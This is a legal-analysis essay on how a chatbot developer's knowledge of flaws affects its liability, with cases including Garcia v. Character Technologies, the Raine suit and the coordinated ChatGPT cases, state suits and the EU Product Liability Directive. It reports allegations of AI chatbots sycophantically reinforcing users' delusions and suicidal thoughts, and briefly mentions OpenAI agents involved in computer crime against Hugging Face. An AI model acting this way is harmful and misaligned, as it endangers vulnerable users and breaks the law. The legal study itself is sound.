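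Allan Brooks's report to OpenAI went first to an automated screener. Software isn't a legal agent, but OpenAI chose it to handle complaints, and it would be strange if a company could avoid notice by having nobody read them. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, an organization has notice from the time a message would have reached the right person if the organization had used due diligence, which includes reasonable routines for passing on important information. The code governs business transactions rather than injuries, but a court could apply similar reasoning to an injury claim.

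If OpenAI's reply to Jane Doe's report of a stalker is genuine, it is strong evidence that the company had notice in November 2025, but it doesn't show that anyone there believed or confirmed what she wrote. Whether anyone did matters little for negligence, since a reasonable company would have checked, but it matters much more for punitive damages.

Doe may also want to combine her email with the earlier weapons flag and the man's own messages, which different parts of OpenAI handled. A federal appeals court allowed this kind of combination in a 1987 criminal case against the Bank of New England, but other courts have refused to infer a company's intent from scattered facts. For negligence, she can argue more simply that a reasonable company would have connected the three.

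Brooks wrote to OpenAI after his three-week spiral had ended, so his email can't prove what the company knew when the spiral began. For that, he has to rely on earlier signals, such as the emails that reached OpenAI's executives in March 2025. His report is more useful to people harmed after him. They can offer it as proof that OpenAI received a warning, even where the hearsay rule would bar it as proof that the warning was true. Judges also tend to require less similarity between incidents to prove notice than to prove a defect.

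### Google's internal research in the Garcia case

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbot characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all her claims proceed except the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge must assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the order shows only which claims could succeed if those allegations are proved.

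Knowledge mattered most to the claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability wrong, because strict liability requires no knowledge. Conway disagreed and let Garcia try to prove that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

The standard came from bank fraud cases. A bank that overlooks odd transactions on a customer's account doesn't have actual knowledge of the fraud, even if it was reckless not to notice. But in one Ponzi scheme case, the bank's fraud investigator had allegedly found unusual activity in the accounts, and an internal report contained many entries about them. The appeals court considered that enough to infer actual knowledge.

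Garcia alleged that Google's internal reports revealed defects in LaMDA, the model on which she says Character Technologies built its product. She also alleged that several Google employees had studied the dangers to users, and that Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Conway found that these allegations, if true, described more than ignored warning signs and could support an inference of actual knowledge.

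The inference seems generous. As the order quotes them, the employees were concerned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. That is a general worry about language models, taken from a published academic paper, and is much weaker than knowing that a particular app would endanger a child. The law professor Eric Goldman adds in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider evidence of any corrective measures Google took after 2021. The parties later settled, so no jury weighed that evidence.

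Character Technologies' alleged awareness of the risk helped establish its duty of care. Under Florida law, a company that creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take steps to reduce it. Conway wrote that the complaint was "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew of the app's dangers.

The failure-to-warn claim also survived. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. The defendants objected that she hadn't claimed to habitually read software warnings, but Conway knew of no authority that required her to claim this. So a warning can matter legally even if the user would have ignored it, because a parent might have acted on it.

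The design defects alleged in Garcia included the lack of a way to report problems. Developers that avoid collecting complaints so they won't learn of flaws therefore take a risk, because the lack of a reporting channel may itself support a claim that doesn't require the developer to have known about the flaw.

### Raine and the coordinated California cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, after he died at 16. The law firm Anderson Kill describes their claims as strict liability and negligence. The parents argue that ChatGPT's design and the way it reinforced their son's thoughts made his death reasonably foreseeable, and that the lack of effective safeguards was a design defect.

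The Raines' main evidence about Adam in particular comes from OpenAI's moderation system. Their complaint alleges that the system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that OpenAI did not intervene. If no employee saw those flags, they resemble the warning signs in the bank cases and may not prove actual knowledge. They are better evidence of negligence, because OpenAI had built a system to detect this danger and could have set it up to trigger a response.

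On February 3, 2026, a judge coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raine and Brooks cases, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. The order in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused the suits until the courts assigned a judge to the whole group. It did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. OpenAI had supported coordination, while the Raines and one other plaintiff had opposed it.

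The petition for coordination alleges that OpenAI failed to warn consumers and released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. It blames heightened sycophancy, humanlike mannerisms and a memory that stored intimate details, and calls these design choices "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users". The petition supports this allegation of constructive knowledge with psychological research on chatbots. To show what OpenAI could have known, each plaintiff needs research published before the harm in their case.

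Coordination could also let plaintiffs share evidence of internal warnings. According to the petition, the parties are likely to exchange terabytes of data and question many witnesses. If those records include an early warning about sycophancy, every plaintiff harmed after the warning could cite it without having to find it separately.

The group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiff in that story, Charbel Habib, lost a 15-year-old son in April 2026, eight months after the Raines sued. By then OpenAI had heard the allegation that ChatGPT could encourage a suicidal teenager. Habib would still have to show that the same flaw remained and that OpenAI's changes in the meantime were inadequate.

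In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, claims that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's risks. In another procedural ruling, a judge refused in April 2026 to pause that case while the state suit over his mother's death went ahead (Daily Journal, 2026).

### The suits by state governments

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), accuses them of deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. It alleges that they raced to dominate the market "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT".

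Much of Florida's evidence concerns the gap between OpenAI's advertising and its product. The complaint cites advertisements that present ChatGPT as a reliable helper with health care and farming without mentioning that it makes mistakes. It contrasts them with an international study that found errors in about 45 percent of chatbots' answers about world events. The study can help prove deception, which doesn't require knowledge, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI knew its model encouraged delusions or violence.

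The claim against Altman personally depends more on what he knew and did. Florida alleges that he chose which features went into production. It also cites a *New Yorker* article, based on more than 100 interviews, about what the complaint calls his disregard for safety. Except when describing the defendants' public statements, the state makes its allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it believes them but doesn't claim firsthand knowledge.

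On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share outside lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages. The eight complaints therefore do not represent independent investigations.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. As evidence that the company should have known, they cite several whistleblowers and other internal critics, as well as OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its AI agents were involved in computer crime against the AI company Hugging Face. Those admissions have little to do with sycophancy, but the states also describe the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as a way to build dependence and increase use. If internal records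 showed that OpenAI chose sycophancy for that purpose, they would be stronger evidence than a user's complaint.

California's attorney general followed with a lawsuit in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. OpenAI's knowledge could be important to the nuisance claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous there. The state may similarly have to show that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for uses it knew were dangerous.

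These government suits are recent and have so far produced accusations, not findings, about what OpenAI knew. Social media litigation gives some idea of how plaintiffs might use internal warnings. Plaintiffs there relied heavily on companies' own research and messages about harm to young users, and in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict shows that such a case can succeed, but not which documents persuaded the jurors. Meta's settlement with states that August is even weaker evidence of what the company knew, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

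### Is a chatbot a product?

OpenAI argues in the California cases that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and they have split over whether social media platforms are products. A Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit, because the claim concerned the app's distracting design and not any ideas in it.

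Conway drew the same line in Garcia's case. She treated the chatbot app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Sycophancy is harder to classify, because one reply that tells a patient to stop medication looks like expression, while a training method that rewards agreement looks like design. Reports that document a pattern across many users should therefore help plaintiffs more than a report of a single shocking reply.

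The developer's knowledge would matter more if a court ruled that ChatGPT is a service, because plaintiffs would have to rely more on negligence. To prove negligence, they would need to show what the developer knew or should have known, which strict liability for design does not require.

### Speech and Section 230

The defendants in Garcia's case also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She doubted that a language model's choice of words expressed a human being's message.

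*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The objection has some force, since a chatbot's reply can inform or persuade a reader as a book does. But the law professor Mary Anne Franks says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that speech doesn't automatically receive constitutional protection.

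Knowledge can weaken a free-speech defense. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which had conceded for purposes of the case that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book. A developer that merely knows its model is sometimes sycophantic is in a very different position.

Another possible defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have applied it even after a service received complaints. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man lost even though he had repeatedly told the company about false posts that used his name and phone number. If the same rule covered chatbots, the nurse's email would be of almost no use in court.

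Developers may struggle to invoke Section 230 because a chatbot's words come from their own model. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated content might fall outside the statute for this reason. Conway's order doesn't discuss Section 230. A developer would have a better argument if its chatbot had only reproduced a harmful passage from someone else's website.

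### Causation and misuse

Proof that a developer knew of a flaw doesn't show that the flaw caused a particular injury. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both points are serious, but neither is conclusive, because a product can worsen an existing illness and repeated directions to seek help don't excuse a harmful reply that contributed to a death.

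Causation is especially hard to prove in failure-to-warn claims about delusions, because a user who already believes that a chatbot has revealed a secret might dismiss any warning. The plaintiff has a better argument if the warning would have come before the belief took hold or would have reached a relative.

OpenAI also blamed misuse in the Raine case, pointing out that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. Product makers generally remain responsible for misuse they could reasonably foresee. Each credible report of people using a chatbot dangerously makes the next case easier to foresee and so weakens this defense.

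### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

American law usually imposes no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from a 1976 California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which requires a psychotherapist to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot isn't a therapist, and its developer may never have read the conversation.

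OpenAI relies on the lack of such a duty in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, the suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, who lost her husband in the attack, sued in May 2026 and said in a statement that OpenAI "knew this would happen" (Fortune, 2026). The complaint, as quoted in LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), alleges only that ChatGPT, and by extension OpenAI, "should have realized" that the gunman's messages would lead to mass casualties.

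That is constructive knowledge, which depends on whether reasonable monitoring would have detected the plan. OpenAI denies that it could have known and has asked the court to dismiss the case. It has also raised a First Amendment defense, which Joshi says doesn't protect its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Florida law gives Joshi some help. A company can owe a duty to anyone within the "zone of risk" that its conduct foreseeably creates, and the state's strict liability rules protect injured bystanders as well as buyers. Conway relied on the zone-of-risk rule in Garcia's case, but the person who died in that case was the user. OpenAI can also argue that the gunman's own decision to kill was the real cause.

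Doe has a stronger argument about notice because she named the user and asked OpenAI to act. A court could recognize a duty to respond to such a specific warning without requiring developers to predict every crime by a stranger.

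## Whether liability for knowledge discourages looking

If Jane Doe's email to OpenAI helps her win damages, other developers may prefer not to receive such emails. A developer could close its complaints address, exclude delusions from its bug bounty and tell engineers to discuss unfavorable test results by phone. Plaintiffs would then have less proof of what the developer knew, and the developer would find fewer flaws.

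In *Zeran v. America Online*, the 1997 case about false posts, a US appeals court reasoned that liability based on notice would discourage online services from screening users' posts, because screening would give them more notice and so expose them to more lawsuits.

The evidence that companies behave this way is mostly anecdotal. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality, an allegation Meta denied.

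### What looking costs

Suppose a developer hears that its chatbot may be worsening users' delusions, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is. If so, the flaw will do $10 million of harm if left unrepaired. An investigation would cost $50,000 and certainly find any such flaw. The repair would cost $1 million and take months, during which users would still suffer $4 million of the harm.

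If the developer pays only for harm it knew about, ignoring the report costs it nothing. If it investigates, it can expect to pay $50,000 plus 20 percent of $5 million, or $1.05 million, because it would knowingly keep a flawed chatbot running during the repair. It saves about a million dollars by not looking, while its users can expect $1.2 million more harm.

If the developer has to pay whether or not it knew, ignoring the report costs it 20 percent of $10 million, or $2 million. Investigating still costs $1.05 million, so it investigates. The economist Steven Shavell argued more generally in 1992 that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about risks, because they pay for the harm either way.

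Many victims never sue, which weakens the incentive. In this example, strict liability makes investigating worthwhile only if the developer pays for more than about 21 percent of the harm. The example leaves out the developer's other reasons to look, such as keeping its customers and avoiding bad publicity.

### Rules that make ignorance less useful

Constructive knowledge makes a developer liable for ignoring the report only if plaintiffs can prove that a reasonable company would have investigated. If they succeed half the time, ignoring the report costs the developer $1 million on average, slightly less than investigating. If they succeed 60 percent of the time, it costs $1.2 million, and investigating is cheaper. Plaintiffs are more likely to succeed if the report is dated and specific, which is one reason for outsiders to include those details.

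Willful blindness counts as knowledge even for claims that require actual knowledge. A defendant is willfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. In a 2011 patent case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known of the patent. An executive who switches off a delusion detector because it would probably find too many cases might meet the test for willful blindness, but a company that merely leaves a crowded inbox unread probably would not.

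A third rule protects companies that make repairs. Under Federal Rule 407, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. An English judge gave the classic reason in 1869, mocking the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The plaintiff can use the later measure for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company disputes that.

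The rule protects only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury, as North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* explains. In federal court, someone harmed by GPT-4o on April 26, 2025 could not use OpenAI's rollback two days later to prove a defect, but the rule would not stop someone harmed in May from doing so.

California's version, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, bars evidence of later repairs only when it is offered to prove negligence or culpable conduct. In 1974 the state's supreme court held that the section doesn't apply to strict liability, in a case about a vehicle whose maker had switched to a stronger metal for the gearbox after an accident. The court doubted that a mass producer would forgo an improvement, and risk many more injuries, just to keep evidence from one plaintiff. In the coordinated California cases, plaintiffs may therefore be able to use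 OpenAI's later repairs to prove a design defect but not negligence. The strict liability exception won't help them if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

An internal investigation has less legal protection than the repair that follows it. McQuillan (2023) points out in *Limiting Limited Liability* that Rule 407 doesn't define the measures it covers, so courts disagree about what qualifies. Many federal courts hold that the rule doesn't cover investigations, because finding a cause doesn't by itself make a product safer. A developer can therefore change a system prompt fairly safely, but its written explanation of why the change was necessary could be used as evidence against it.

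### The cost of candor

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 quote the company's published admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Doe and Allan Brooks also cite what OpenAI has published about users in distress.

American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it. OpenAI acknowledged in its second postmortem on the April 2025 update that no release check had tested for sycophancy. A plaintiff could use that admission in a negligence case, but would find little of use in the less detailed first postmortem. Texas makes the legal risk of candor explicit in Rule 407 of its Rules of Evidence, under which a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser is admissible to prove the defect.

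Staying silent is also legally risky, because a company that hides a known flaw invites claims for deception and failure to warn, and plaintiffs may obtain its internal postmortem anyway. Disclosure therefore adds the most legal risk when it reveals something that would otherwise never have come out. OpenAI published detailed figures on delusions in October 2025 but none in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. A cautious lawyer would have preferred to omit them, though nothing shows that lawsuits were the reason.

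### The EU's Product Liability Directive

A developer's knowledge will soon matter much less under European law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, the harm and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

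Software is a product under the directive even if customers reach it through the cloud, and AI providers count as manufacturers. In Europe, this settles the product-or-service dispute that OpenAI is fighting in California. But "information" is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court ruled against a reader of an Austrian newspaper column that had mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. It held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

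A chatbot developer could argue that a harmful reply is like that column. The injured person has a good argument that the defect lies in the software that produced the reply. According to the EU directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They cannot use this defense if the defect was caused by software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the product remains under their control. A manufacturer keeps control while it can supply updates, as the developer of a hosted chatbot always can. A sycophantic update like the one in April 2025 would therefore be the developer's responsibility even if the original release had been sound.

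Under another defense, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while it controlled the product. A developer cannot establish this defense by leaving emails unread, because the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the developer knew. Researchers have been testing models for sycophancy since 2022, so a developer would struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered sycophancy in its model.

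The directive also requires the developer to disclose relevant evidence once an injured person's claim is plausible, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if similar cases show that such defects typically cause such harm. Pooled reports from other users could help establish that pattern. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

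Developers still have a reason not to look, because they have to disclose only evidence at their disposal and can't hand over a study they never carried out. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, adds that many EU countries don't protect a company's messages with its in-house lawyers from disclosure. But a developer with few records will also have little evidence to rebut a presumption. The directive seems to discourage ignorance more than it encourages record-keeping.

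It also sensibly provides that a developer can't make a defective chatbot safe by listing everything that might go wrong. Under the same rules, an update doesn't by itself prove that the previous version was defective, though a court may take a recall into account.

### Psychological harm

The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which the preamble describes as certified harm that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. A psychosis that a psychiatrist has diagnosed would very likely qualify, while three weeks of embarrassment over a false discovery would not. The Dutch bill doesn't expressly require medical recognition, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

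If the harm qualifies, the injured person can recover lost income and medical costs. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The directive excludes purely financial loss, so someone who lost their savings on a chatbot's bad advice but stayed healthy could not claim under it. It also excludes claims for discrimination alone.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

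### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. At least Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia and Germany have finished. Germany published its law on October 27, while Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Sweden's bill would take effect on January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

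In August, Reed Smith counted 12 countries with draft laws, including Germany and Sweden, and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The laws will also differ. Finland's draft omits the defense based on scientific knowledge, so a developer there could be liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

The delays matter because people generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive. Ireland had taken only initial steps by August. If it has no new law by January 2027, the psychiatrist's patient in Dublin would have to sue under the old one, though Irish judges would have to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they could.

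The old rules still apply to chatbots already on the market until the developer makes a substantial modification. Replacing the underlying model would probably count, but adding a sentence to the system prompt probably would not.

### Protection for prompt disclosure

In the United States, where many legal claims still depend on what the defendant knew, a legislature could reward developers for looking for flaws. The table applies two possible changes to the earlier example, assuming the developer must pay only for harm it knew about.

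| Change to the rule | Expected cost of ignoring the report | Expected cost of investigating |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1.05 million |
| No liability for harm during a prompt, disclosed repair | $0 | $250,000 |
| Presumed knowledge if the developer ignores the report | $2 million | $1.05 million |
| Both | $2 million | $250,000 |

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a version of the first change in 2025. Her bill would make a developer immune from many lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use its AI, if it publishes documentation on the model and its known failures and updates it within 30 days of discovering an important new failure. The immunity wouldn't apply when someone talks to a chatbot at home.

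Environmental law has an older precedent: the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation itself, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60. A company generally loses this benefit if an outsider has already reported the violation. Copying that condition would reward AI developers for their own testing but not for reviewing reports from outsiders.

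The argument for protection is that it reduces what a developer pays for disclosing a flaw. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found in 2012 that a duty to disclose can, on its own, discourage companies from learning about risks, because they can no longer keep bad news to themselves. But as the table shows, protection alone doesn't give developers a financial reason to look, because those that don't look still pay nothing. Protection also leaves injured users to bear the $4 million of harm that occurs during the repair. A Green member of the European Parliament, quoted by Stanciuc, objected more generally to treating technology companies gently: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." A narrower protection would spare the developer punitive damages but still make it compensate victims.

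### Confidential reporting on the aviation model

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET proposed that AI incident reporting combine mandatory, voluntary and public reports, drawing on reporting systems in transport, health care and cybersecurity.

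A similar system could collect near misses from AI companies' employees, such as a dangerous update that testers caught the day before release. Those cases rarely reach a court, so plaintiffs would lose little. But aviation's system works because the regulator can suspend a pilot's license, and so can offer to waive the suspension in exchange for a report. No American agency licenses people to train chatbots. Removing names would also provide less anonymity, since only a few companies have hundreds of millions of users and the details of an update might identify the developer.

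The aviation system also doesn't protect airlines from passengers' lawsuits. If Congress extended confidentiality to records of confirmed harm, people like Brooks could lose their best evidence. And if reports about validation spirals stayed confidential, users would get no warning. An aviation-style system therefore suits near misses better than flaws already affecting the public.

### A presumption of knowledge after an unanswered report

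The last proposal would presume that a developer knows the contents of a credible report if it fails to respond by a deadline. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule for websites that host users' content. A notice gives the host actual knowledge of illegal content if a careful host could recognize the illegality without detailed legal analysis. Under the proposed presumption, a chatbot developer would gain nothing by leaving a report unread, and plaintiffs would not have to prove who opened it.

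The *Zeran* court objected that, under notice-based liability, a service would receive too many complaints to investigate and would delete whatever people complained about. A chatbot developer might similarly make its model refuse to discuss mental health. People could also use AI to send thousands of reports, hoping that one would go unanswered.

These are good reasons to limit the presumption to reports that meet the standard for credible notice and arrive through a channel the developer has published. The developer should also be able to rebut the presumption by showing that it investigated reasonably and found nothing. An automatic acknowledgement, like OpenAI's replies to Brooks, shouldn't count as a response. A developer could still avoid the presumption by not publishing a channel, so the law would have to require one.
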